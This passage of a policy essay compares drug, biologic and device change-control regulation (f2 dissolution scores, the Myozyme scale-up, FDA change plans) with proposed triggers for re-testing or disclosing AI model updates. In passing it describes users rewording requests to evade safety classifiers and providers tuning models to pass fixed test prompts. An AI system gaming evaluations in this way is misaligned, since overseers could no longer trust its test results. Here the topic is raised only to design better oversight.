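The company cannot avoid the stricter levels by going from 4 mg to 5 mg one year and to 6 mg the next, because the FDA measures each change from the approved target composition. The FDA also limits the combined change in all inactive ingredients to 5% of the tablet's weight for Level 1 and 10% for Level 2.

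Adding the same extra lubricant to two tablets can require a laboratory test for one and a study in people for the other, so in this respect the system does sort by potential harm. Warfarin and lithium are on the FDA's list of drugs with a narrow therapeutic range, which means the gap between an effective dose and a harmful one is small. Any change in their inactive ingredients beyond the Level 1 limits goes straight to Level 3. The same rule applies to drugs that both dissolve poorly and pass poorly through the gut wall.

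Suppose that the 6 mg tablet contains a drug that is not on the list and dissolves well, but passes slowly through the gut wall. The company then has to show that the new tablet releases its drug much as the old one did. Under the FDA's *Dissolution Testing of Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (1997), it tests 12 tablets of each version in the same liquid and records the average percentage dissolved at set times. It can then calculate the similarity factor, f₂:

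f₂ = 50 × log₁₀ { 100 ÷ √[1 + (1/n) × Σ(Rₜ − Tₜ)²] }

Here Rₜ is the percentage of the old tablet's drug that has dissolved at time t, Tₜ is the percentage for the new tablet, and n is the number of measurement times. The symbol Σ means the squared differences at all those times are added together. If the two tablets dissolve identically, every difference is zero and f₂ is 100. The FDA generally considers the two similar if f₂ is 50 or more.

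| Minutes | Old tablet, % dissolved | New tablet, % dissolved | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| 30 | 62 | 55 | 7 | 49 |
| 45 | 78 | 73 | 5 | 25 |
| 60 | 90 | 87 | 3 | 9 |

In this invented example, the squared differences average 36.75 and f₂ is about 60.6, so the new tablet passes. If it had lagged the old tablet by 10 percentage points at every measurement, the average would have been 100. Its f₂ would then have been 50 × log₁₀(100/√(1 + 100)), or about 49.9, and it would have narrowly missed the pass mark of 50. The pass mark therefore corresponds to a uniform difference of just under 10 points.

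Because f₂ depends on an average, it can hide a large difference at one time point. If the two tablets matched at three of the four times but differed by 19 points at the other, they would still pass with a score of about 51. A company could also raise the score by taking more measurements after both tablets had dissolved completely. Two extra measurements with no difference would lift the failing score of 49.9 to about 54. To prevent this, the FDA allows only one measurement after both versions have passed 85% dissolved. It also limits how much individual tablets may vary if the company uses their average, and it mentions similarity at every time point, as well as overall, as a sign that profiles match.

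The FDA recommends comparing the new tablet with the most recent batch made before the change, but it also expects later production to remain comparable with the batches the company used in the studies supporting approval.

Regulators can rely this heavily on dissolution tests because a tablet's drug must dissolve before the body can absorb it. Some drugs dissolve so quickly that absorption depends on how fast the stomach empties, and small differences between tablets then hardly matter. The FDA also finds that a laboratory dissolution test is very often more sensitive than a study in people, so it can reveal a difference before patients are affected. The link is weaker for highly soluble drugs, and the agency accepts that laboratory results may not correlate with human results for them. f₂ also can't detect a new impurity, so the company has to look for one with other tests. Still, dissolution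 gives researchers an inexpensive way to check a changed tablet for most of the harm it could do.

### Why biological products face stricter rules

Living cells make many biological products, and small changes in the cells' surroundings can alter what they make. The FDA's rule for licensed biological products, section 601.12 (*Changes to an approved application* in the eCFR), sorts changes into the same three classes, but it requires the company to demonstrate "the lack of adverse effect" through validation or through laboratory or clinical studies before distributing the changed product. Section 314.70 requires the maker of a conventional drug only to assess the effects of a change.

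Several kinds of change automatically count as major, including a different cell line, a new master cell bank (the frozen stock from which the company grows its production cells) and a different method of removing viruses. A company may only distribute the changed product as soon as the FDA receives its supplement in certain circumstances, for example where the FDA has long experience with that type of change or the company has validated the change under a protocol the FDA had already approved. If a company repeatedly breaks the rules, the FDA can require prior approval for every change it proposes.

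The main scientific reason for strictness is that nobody can describe these products completely. A chemist can usually establish the full structure of a small-molecule drug. Alglucosidase alfa, an enzyme that hamster cells produce for patients with Pompe disease, is a chain of amino acids with seven sites where the cells attach sugars. These sugars vary from molecule to molecule, and *Glycoproteomics of a Single Protein* puts the number of resulting forms in the tens of thousands. Some forms include mannose-6-phosphate, a sugar group crucial for getting the enzyme into the compartment of the patient's cells where it works. Two batches with the same chain of amino acids can therefore differ in how much of the enzyme reaches its target.

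Regulators deal with this through comparability, which means evidence that the product made after a change matches the earlier one closely enough in quality, safety and effect. The shared guideline is Q5E of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body in which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards. Comparable products need not be identical, but the company must know enough about any difference to conclude that it will do no harm. The company starts with laboratory analysis of the old and new versions, and moves on to animal studies, trials in people or both only if doubt remains.

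*Nonclinical comparability studies of recombinant human arylsulfatase A addressing manufacturing process changes* (Wright, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the middle stage for another enzyme, then still in clinical development. The researchers' company, Shire, changed the manufacturing process to make it more robust and efficient, and the new version of the enzyme had more mannose-6-phosphate and more sialic acid, another sugar. The researchers compared the two versions' effects in mice, their distribution through the body in rats and their levels over time in monkeys, and tested the new version for toxicity in monkeys. The extra mannose-6-phosphate might have been an improvement, but the company could not assume so from the chemistry alone. Regulators have reason to worry about small differences, because laboratory tests may not reveal an immune reaction like the one that followed a reformulation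 of the anaemia drug Eprex.

A provider of a hosted AI model can record every weight exactly, which nobody can do for every molecule in a batch of enzyme. But engineers can rarely predict from the altered weights how the model's answers will change, so the evidence for a model update, as for an enzyme, has to come largely from testing what the product does. A similarity score like f₂ would help only if people first agreed on a measurement that tracks harm as closely as dissolution tracks a drug's absorption.

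### The scale-up of alglucosidase alfa

Patients with Pompe disease lack a working form of an enzyme, and their muscles degenerate. Genzyme's replacement, alglucosidase alfa, went on sale in Europe and the United States in 2006 under the name Myozyme. According to Chemistry World's *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up*, European regulators approved the enzyme made in a 2000-litre reactor, while the FDA approved the enzyme made in a 160-litre one. The small reactor could not meet American demand, so Genzyme asked the FDA to accept enzyme from the larger reactor as well.

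In April 2008, Genzyme (2008) announced that the FDA had compared the biochemical characteristics of the enzymes from the two reactors and classified them as different products. The enzymes differed in their sugars, and the FDA wanted clinical data on the larger-scale version. Genzyme had to apply for a new licence. If the FDA had found the enzymes comparable, the company could have supplemented its existing licence instead. Production had scaled up 12.5-fold. A tablet maker that increased its batch size by the same factor, with the same equipment design and procedures, could file a changes-being-effected supplement containing stability and dissolution data.

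Genzyme objected that both versions were safe and effective. It pointed out that 41 countries had approved the larger-scale enzyme and that about 900 patients were taking it, including 138 American adults in a temporary access programme. This was useful evidence about safety, but showing that the two versions worked equally well would have required comparing similar patients on each. The FDA had a specific reason for doubt, because it had found a difference in a feature that affects whether the enzyme reaches the muscle. Lincoln Tsang of the UK BioIndustry Association told Chemistry World that outcomes can vary even within one agency, because officials must judge the data in each case.

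This cautious classification contributed to a delay that affected patients. In an update published by the patient organisation AMDA (2009), Genzyme reported that Americans under 18 were still receiving the 160-litre product, while adults on the temporary programme received the 2000-litre one. According to BioPharm International, Genzyme also had to resolve problems raised in an FDA warning letter before the agency would approve the new application. The company later sought approval for the output of a 4000-litre reactor instead.

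The FDA approved that version in 2010 as Lumizyme, but only for patients aged eight and over whose disease had begun after infancy and who did not have an enlarged heart. Infants still had to rely on the scarce product from the small reactor. The European Union, meanwhile, allowed the 4000-litre enzyme for patients of all ages. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2015), European regulators had relied on the enzyme's physical and chemical comparability with the product made at the intermediate scale.

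To extend the American approval to infants, Genzyme began a trial in 2012 that compared the 160-litre and 4000-litre products in babies up to a year old. It planned to enrol 24 babies and measure how much their enlarged hearts had shrunk after 52 weeks of treatment. On 1 August 2014, when only four babies had enrolled, the FDA extended Lumizyme's approval to all Pompe patients, and Genzyme ended the trial. Three of the four had received the 160-litre product and one the 4000-litre product. The European Medicines Agency concluded that this was too few patients to show whether the two products were comparable.

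CenterWatch reported that the FDA had instead reviewed newly available information, found the products "chemically and biochemically comparable", and therefore expected them to be similarly safe and effective. BioCentury (2014) noted that the agency also ended a programme that had restricted Lumizyme to the patients it was approved for.

The case shows that two experienced regulators can examine the same kind of difference and disagree about its potential for harm. The 2014 finding does not establish that the 2008 decision was a mistake, because the FDA was looking at the output of a different reactor and had information it had lacked six years earlier. The case also shows why a regulator cannot treat every doubt as a reason for a human trial. A rare disease may have too few patients for a trial to provide an answer quickly, and some of them may go without a product that would have helped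 while everyone waits.

### How the classes are changing

The FDA has moved changes between classes, mostly to classes with lighter requirements. ECA Academy's *Post-Approval Changes* describes an FDA guidance that lists manufacturing changes companies used to file as supplements, but which the agency now generally considers low-risk enough for an annual report. A similar guidance for some biological products covers monoclonal antibodies and other recombinant products, among others, but not vaccines, blood products or cell and gene therapies, according to ECA Academy's *FDA Guidance on CMC Change Management for Biologics and Notifications published*.

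The FDA makes fine distinctions even about the colour of tablets. Removing a colouring has long been a minor change, but under a 1997 guidance changing a tablet's colour was a major one. A draft guidance would let companies make some colour changes through a CBE-30 supplement. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reported that trade groups for generic and brand-name drug makers largely supported the draft, while groups for makers of inactive ingredients raised several concerns.

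In March 2026 the FDA opened a wider review by asking for comments on five SUPAC guidances. It still considers their risk-based principle sound, but said that methods for identifying and controlling manufacturing risks have improved since the 1990s and that some recommendations may conflict with newer ICH guidelines or have been superseded by them. The agency asked companies whether they can readily find the right level for a change, which sections it should remove, and whether it should combine the guidances. Comments were originally due by 1 June, but after requests for more time, the FDA (2026) reopened the comment period on 11 June and extended it to 13 July. The notice's online page showed 53 comments. RAPS's *Pharma groups say SUPAC guidelines should be updated, better aligned with ICH* reports that two American industry groups and one Indian group asked the agency to align the guidances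 with modern manufacturing and the ICH standards.

One of those standards, Q12, would let a company that has studied its process closely make the forecast itself. The company can use what it knows to justify which conditions it must report changes to, and can manage many other changes within its own quality system. This could be more accurate than using a table from 1995, since the company may know that a listed change is harmless for its particular drug. However, a reviewer or competitor can use the table without access to the company's research. If the FDA moves further towards Q12, it will rely more on inspecting how well companies understand their own processes and less on numerical limits, such as 0.25% of a tablet's weight for a change in lubricant.

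## Agreeing in advance which changes may proceed

Under the changed product rule and the FDA's manufacturing supplements, a company classifies each change when it wants to make it, and may then have to wait for approval. The wait is tolerable for a tablet whose recipe changes every few years, but not for software its maker wants to retrain every month. A regulator can instead approve a change protocol, a plan that names the permitted changes, the tests for each and the results required. The regulator reviews the plan once, and a change that passes the tests goes ahead with a lighter filing or none.

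The argument for agreeing in advance is that a regulator would ask much the same questions about every routine change, so it may as well settle them at the start. Agreeing on the tests beforehand also prevents a company from looking at some results and then choosing tests that its product will pass.

### Protocols for drug changes

Section 314.70(e) in the eCFR lets a drug company submit a protocol for specified types of manufacturing change. The protocol describes the tests and studies the company will run, and the results that would show no adverse effect on the drug. The FDA must approve the protocol, either in the original application or through a prior approval supplement, and must also approve any later changes to it.

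In return, the FDA may accept a lighter type of filing for the change itself, such as a changes-being-effected supplement instead of a prior approval supplement. The justification given in the regulation is that using an agreed protocol reduces the risk of an adverse effect. The protocol can therefore move a change to a lower class in the FDA's system of sorting changes by potential harm.

Advance agreement works especially well for extending a drug's expiry date, because the company and the FDA know beforehand what will change, how it could harm patients (the drug might degrade) and which measurements would reveal the problem. The company stores production batches for the full proposed shelf life and tests them under a protocol the FDA has approved. If the batches pass, the company can include the new date in its next annual report.

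### Established conditions and Q12

ICH's Q12 guideline, *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management*, extends this approach across countries to reduce delays. According to ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, worldwide approval of even a simple manufacturing change could take more than five years.

Q12 calls the details whose changes a company must report "established conditions". Slides from the PDA (2024), an association for drug manufacturing, define them as legally binding information considered necessary to assure the product's quality and the consistency of the process. A company reports changes to them under categories agreed with the regulator beforehand. A tablet maker might show that mixing time affects its tablets but the mixer's speed does not, and propose only the time as an established condition. If the regulator accepted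 this, it would not be notified when the speed changed, even if the company was wrong and speed does affect the tablets.

Q12 also provides for a post-approval change management protocol, which has two steps. The company first submits a description of the change it plans, its assessment of the risks, the studies it will do, the results it must obtain and the type of filing it proposes to use afterwards. Once the regulator has approved this, the company carries out the studies and, if the results meet the criteria, reports the change in the agreed way. Otherwise, it must follow the ordinary rules.

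### Plans for AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA has applied the idea most fully to AI in medical devices, such as software that reads X-rays. A significant change to a device generally needs a new submission to the agency. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* recounts, the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019, and Congress authorised it in 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It keeps the basic structure of the FDA's December 2024 version, which sets out the three parts of a plan:

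- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also states whether software or people will carry out the update, whether every device will receive the same version, and how often updates will come.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It links every listed change to particular tests and pass marks.
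- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within its approved indications (the conditions and patients it is for). If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release the change. The manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a loose cable. Retesting is sensible in that case, but the exception lets the manufacturer judge which failures count.

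A drug company whose change meets its agreed protocol still files something with the FDA, but a device manufacturer whose change meets its plan only has to record it in its own quality system. The FDA may not see the evidence until an inspection or a later submission. Users should learn of the change sooner, because the FDA recommends updating the labelling to describe the changes made and the device's current performance. The plan thus replaces repeated approval with disclosure. A silent update to a hosted AI model comes with no such disclosure. The plan also has legal force. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) warns that departing from an authorised plan can make a device "adulterated" or "misbranded", legal terms for products that a company may not sell.

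The FDA allows many devices onto the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version since updated under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparator only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Otherwise, one manufacturer's unreviewed updates could become the standard for another's device.

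### Retraining a patient monitor

The guidance illustrates the method with intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a statistically significant fall in the false-alarm rate. It also requires that sensitivity, the share of real episodes that the software detects, be no more than a fixed margin below the original device's.

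The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose that the original device detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points, so the floor is 87%. The manufacturer tests the retrained model on 1,600 episodes that its developers have never used, and the model detects 1,424 of them, or 89%. A different sample might have given a different figure, so the manufacturer calculates a 95% confidence interval:

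89% ± 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 1,600)

The interval runs from about 87.5% to 90.5%. All of it is above the 87% floor, so the manufacturer can release the update if false alarms have also fallen significantly. If it had tested only 400 episodes and the model had detected 356, the estimate would still be 89%, but the interval would run from about 86% to 92%. The manufacturer could not then rule out a sensitivity below 87%, so it could not release the update under the plan.

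The FDA would, by accepting the floor, agree in advance that the software may miss up to three more emergencies in every hundred in exchange for fewer false alarms. The manufacturer cannot lose another three percentage points at the next retraining, because the margin is measured from the original device. The FDA also expects a comparison with the most recent version. If the manufacturer reuses test episodes, it should explain how it will stop its developers from learning too much about them, since a model tuned to those episodes can pass without being any better for patients.

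In a second version of the scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, which the original could not do. The manufacturer wants to add prediction to the device's approved indications, but it must make a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The plan does not cover unexpected changes in what the model can do, whether they are benefits or faults.

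Changing the test method, even to a better one, can also require a new submission. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answer) from the one in its plan. The retraining is on the approved list, yet the manufacturer still needs a new submission. This stops companies from switching to an easier standard after a disappointing result, but it can also tie them to a standard that medicine has since improved on.

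### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 they found, 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA granted the first plan in the third quarter of 2023.

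The researchers called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and concluded that unidentified barriers remain. Timing may partly explain it, since the FDA did not issue its final guidance until December 2024. Some manufacturers may also have had no significant changes in mind. Another possibility is that a plan specific enough to satisfy the FDA covers too few of the changes a manufacturer will want. The count does not show which of these explanations apply, how many updates manufacturers have released under their plans, or how those updates performed, so the case for plans still rests more on their design than on evidence of how they have worked.

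Outsiders can check the plans only in part. Dabek and colleagues looked in the plans for a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and arrangements for notifying users. Only 72% reported all four.

Even so, regulators are extending the method. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on change plans for medical devices generally. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

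### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes planned in the initial assessment, so providers can make planned changes to other high-risk systems without a new assessment.

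Annex IV requires the documentation to describe the planned changes in detail, along with the technical means of keeping the system compliant. Unlike the FDA's guidance, it does not prescribe tests and pass marks. A larger difference is that, for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The provider can therefore write the plan, assess it and later decide that an update falls within it before any authority reviews the plan or the update.

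These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, had postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

The patient monitor suits a change plan because it has one job, its manufacturer can measure how well it does that job, and the manufacturer knows which change it wants to make. A general-purpose model has no single job. It may draft a contract in one conversation and run code in the next, and its users keep finding new tasks for it. A regulator could not easily tell whether an update had gone beyond the intended use, or decide which requests a representative test should contain. The lack of a defined job is the most serious obstacle, because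 the other requirements depend on having one.

A provider can measure parts of a general-purpose model's behaviour, such as its score on a coding test or how often it refuses dangerous requests, but it has no specification that covers the model's behaviour as a whole. The FDA has met the same problem in medicine. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA's paper is not even draft guidance. MedTech Dive reported that in it the FDA acknowledges there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test. The FDA is considering an assessment loosely based on how doctors qualify. According to the law firm Katten, it would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use. A change plan could require an updated model to pass the same assessment again,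 though the result would still depend on how well the questions represented the work.

Providers can often name changes in advance, such as fine-tuning a model on a certain kind of data or rewriting the system prompt. But the FDA's plans must also specify the resulting performance and show that the change does not harm anything it was meant to leave alone. This is harder for a general-purpose model than for the monitor, because it means checking nearly everything the model can do instead of a short list of measurements.

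### Narrow deployments and narrow updates

Defenders of change plans can reply that regulators need not approve a plan for everything a model does. A hospital might use a general-purpose model only to extract medication names and doses from discharge letters. That use is narrow, and staff can check the output against the letters. A plan could permit new prompts or a new model version, as long as the updated system neither missed nor invented more medicines than the original did.

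The hospital could keep to such a plan only if it controlled when the model changed. If its software used an alias, a model name that the provider can point to a new version, the model could change before anyone had run the tests. The hospital would need a snapshot that stayed fixed until the replacement had passed the tests, and advance notice of changes to other components, such as safety classifiers. The FDA's discussion paper deals with the related problem that a device manufacturer may know little about a model bought from another company. Katten notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own.

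Some updates to general-purpose models are also narrow enough to plan for. A safety classifier that screens requests for help with making weapons resembles the patient monitor, since both are meant to catch real dangers without too many false alarms. A plan could let the provider retrain the classifier at any time, as long as it still caught at least a set share of dangerous requests and blocked no more than a set share of harmless ones. The weak point would be the test set. Unlike patients with a monitor, people who want dangerous help try to evade the classifier by rewording their requests, so it could keep passing an old test while missing more of the dangerous requests users actually send. The plan would have to require new test requests, and someone other than the provider might need to write them.

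## Triggers proposed for AI updates

Without an approved plan, someone has to decide after each update to an AI model whether it requires a public notice, new tests or nothing. A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires disclosure, new testing or new approval once it is met. Lawmakers, AI companies and researchers have proposed triggers based on the computing power used for an update, a legal description such as "substantial", or a measured change in behaviour. Depending on the proposal, the requirements apply to the company that made the model, a company that modifies someone else's model, or a business that only uses one.

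Two hypothetical updates make the rules easier to compare. An AI company sells businesses an office assistant built on its own model, which it trained with about 1.2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It first adds a line to the assistant's system prompt: "Keep answers short and leave out warnings unless the user asks for them." A month later, it fine-tunes the model on 10,000 sample conversations to make the assistant better at arranging meetings. Only the fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and it uses very little computing power.

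### Computing power and elapsed time

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to meet duties such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce any "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. But the Act does not specify when a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

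The European Commission chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it reflects both model size and the amount of training data. The Commission expects a modification on this scale to change the model significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen when it assessed the risks. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute, so modifiers of large models would reach a fixed threshold with less data than modifiers of small ones.

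Few modifications come near the threshold. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects developers to cross it only in "exceptional circumstances", and says this lets them build on existing models without an excessive burden. A company that crosses it usually has to document only its own modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on the full duties for such models.

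Suppose a customer, rather than the provider, had fine-tuned the office assistant's model on the 10,000 conversations. For a model of a given size, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. If the original training used 40 trillion tokens and the conversations contain 10 million, the fine-tune took about one four-millionth of the original compute. The customer would need more than 13 trillion tokens to reach a third of the original compute.

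A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure must use a substitute threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations. For the office assistant's model, this is about a twelfth of the true threshold, so a company that lacked the figure could become a provider when a better-informed company making the same modification would not.

None of this applies to a provider's own updates. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's life, even after release. The Commission found it hard to say where one model ends and another begins when providers merge models, compress them or use one to train another. An earlier draft would have treated a provider's own modification as producing a distinct model once it used about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to *Providers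 of General-Purpose AI Models*, a page by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The office assistant's fine-tune needs about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, a hundredth of that threshold, so it would not have produced a distinct model under the draft either.

The provider has continuing duties instead of a trigger. It must keep its documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, assess the risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. A provider therefore cannot escape these duties by arguing that an update was too small to create a new model. But the duties don't specify which updates need which tests.

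Abraham and Bucknall object that the one-third threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and does not address many changes elsewhere in a deployed system. They describe it as a test of "substantial modification" under Article 25 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, whereas the guidelines decide who counts as the provider of a general-purpose model. The objection holds either way, because the prompt edit uses no training compute and so no compute threshold could cover it. Defenders can reply that the threshold was meant to divide responsibility between companies. Both companies can work out who is responsible before training starts, which they could not do if the threshold depended on test results.

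AI companies have set much lower compute thresholds for testing their own models. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms, had more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no precise way to measure what those improvements added.

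All three companies have since revised these documents. In a survey of company frameworks, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that Anthropic would re-approve its safeguards at least annually, and that OpenAI would run automated tests on every model covered by its framework before deploying it. OpenAI's rule applies to updates only if the company counts releasing an updated model as a new deployment.

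Elapsed time is a crude trigger, but one advantage over compute is that an annual review would cover both the prompt edit and the fine-tune, even if nobody at the company had thought either worth examining. However, the review might come eleven months after customers began using the changed assistant.

### Substantial modification in the AI Act

A legal definition can cover any change, even a one-line edit, because it need not refer to how the developer made the change. Under the AI Act, an unplanned change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for such systems or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

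The office assistant is high-risk if its purpose is to rank job applicants, but not if its purpose is only to arrange meetings. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a system also counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). For an assistant that ranks applicants, removing warnings could be a substantial modification if, for example, recruiters relied on them to know when a ranking was unreliable.

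A customer can also take on a provider's obligations. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that this happens when a business puts its own brand on someone else's system, substantially modifies it or uses it for a high-risk purpose. A firm that started using an ordinary AI office assistant to rank job applicants could become responsible for assessing it, even if the firm never changed the software.

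Mayer Brown reports that operators of AI systems already in service when the high-risk rules take effect will have to follow them only if the system's design later changes significantly. The changed product rule for aircraft similarly leaves an old design under old standards until someone changes it. In both fields, this spares existing products the cost of complying with newer rules, but it also gives their makers a reason to avoid or understate significant changes.

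### Model reports and California's SB 53

For the most advanced general-purpose models, the EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes two levels of testing. Companies that sign the Code run lighter evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points that they choose and justify. They can define the points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the tools available to the model. They do a full risk assessment before first placing the model on the market, and again when certain conditions arise. They need not repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

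Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a company must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the model's risks. Further training might do this by changing what the model can do, and so might new tools or a serious incident. For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the company must also complete the full assessment process before releasing a significant update to an existing model.

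The Code's test is how a change affects the case for safety, so in principle the prompt edit and the fine-tune could each lead to a full reassessment. The prompt edit is harder to classify because the chapter covers models, not the systems built on them, though signatories recognise that they should take account of a foreseeable system architecture and other software around the model. If the company had relied on the assistant's warnings to keep a risk acceptable, it would have to re-examine that risk; otherwise it could reasonably do nothing.

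California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the one behind the office assistant. It requires developers to publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model. The statute does not define that term, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, draws on both SB 53 and the EU Code and includes a section on updating model reports, so a company could try to satisfy both with one procedure.

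The problem with all these descriptions is that the company making the change usually applies them first. American drug law also uses the word "substantial", but anyone can look up many changes in the FDA's guidance, and there is nowhere yet to look up whether adding a line to a system prompt makes a model "substantially modified". The office assistant's maker would probably decide that neither of its updates was a substantial modification, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

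Defenders of general wording can answer that any list written today would soon omit the changes that matter most. Officials can also hold a developer to its own criterion if it has to publish one. The European Commission's power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, including with fines, took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Decisions in particular cases could gradually clarify what "material" means, but they would help outsiders less if they stayed private. Under the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies submit their model reports through a confidential platform.

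### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace "material change" with three triggers, each of which starts a different duty:

- A **capability trigger** applies if an update moves the model's score on a set of benchmarks past a threshold, significantly changes which requests it refuses in a fixed safety test, or gives it a dangerous capability it did not have before. The provider must then fully re-evaluate the model.
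- A **drift trigger** applies if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a calibrated threshold. Testers might compare the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, or count how often the answers follow a required format. The provider must then update its documentation.
- A **component trigger** applies if the provider modifies part of the system around the model, such as the system prompt, a safety classifier, the routing or the available tools. The provider must then log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

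The proposal usefully matches the duty to the kind of evidence. A large shift in capability calls for expensive tests, while a changed classifier may need only a dated entry in a public log. The public can learn of a prompt edit without anyone first having to prove that it is dangerous. The component trigger depends on what the provider altered, as the changed product rule largely does, so it is not really behavioural. It applies to the office assistant's prompt edit immediately, whether or not any answer changes.

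The list of components does not include the model's weights, so fine-tuning would require disclosure only if it pushed the measurements past the capability or drift threshold. The provider might therefore have to disclose a one-line edit to a listed component but not a round of retraining.

How often that happened would depend on the thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall give no figures. They describe their thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much, which are the choices a regulator would find hardest. Aviation guidance can use a 10% increase in design weight as a limit because engineers know roughly how extra weight affects the loads on an airframe. There is no comparable basis for saying that a 3% change in refusals is safe and a 5% change is not. The total could also stay the same while the model begins to refuse harmless requests and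 accept dangerous ones.

Another weakness is that providers could optimise for the tests. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. A provider might keep the answers to the reference prompts steady while the model's behaviour changed on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, but accept that this would only reduce the problem. They also propose legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, since some providers' terms of service restrict such testing.

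They expect providers to resist because thresholds would add compliance costs, expose companies to more audits and reduce the freedom that silent updates now allow. They answer that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already work under similar rules. The comparison shows that an industry can operate under duties to report changes. It supports the behavioural thresholds less well, because those industries can usually name the property they need to measure.

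### Tests run by the customer

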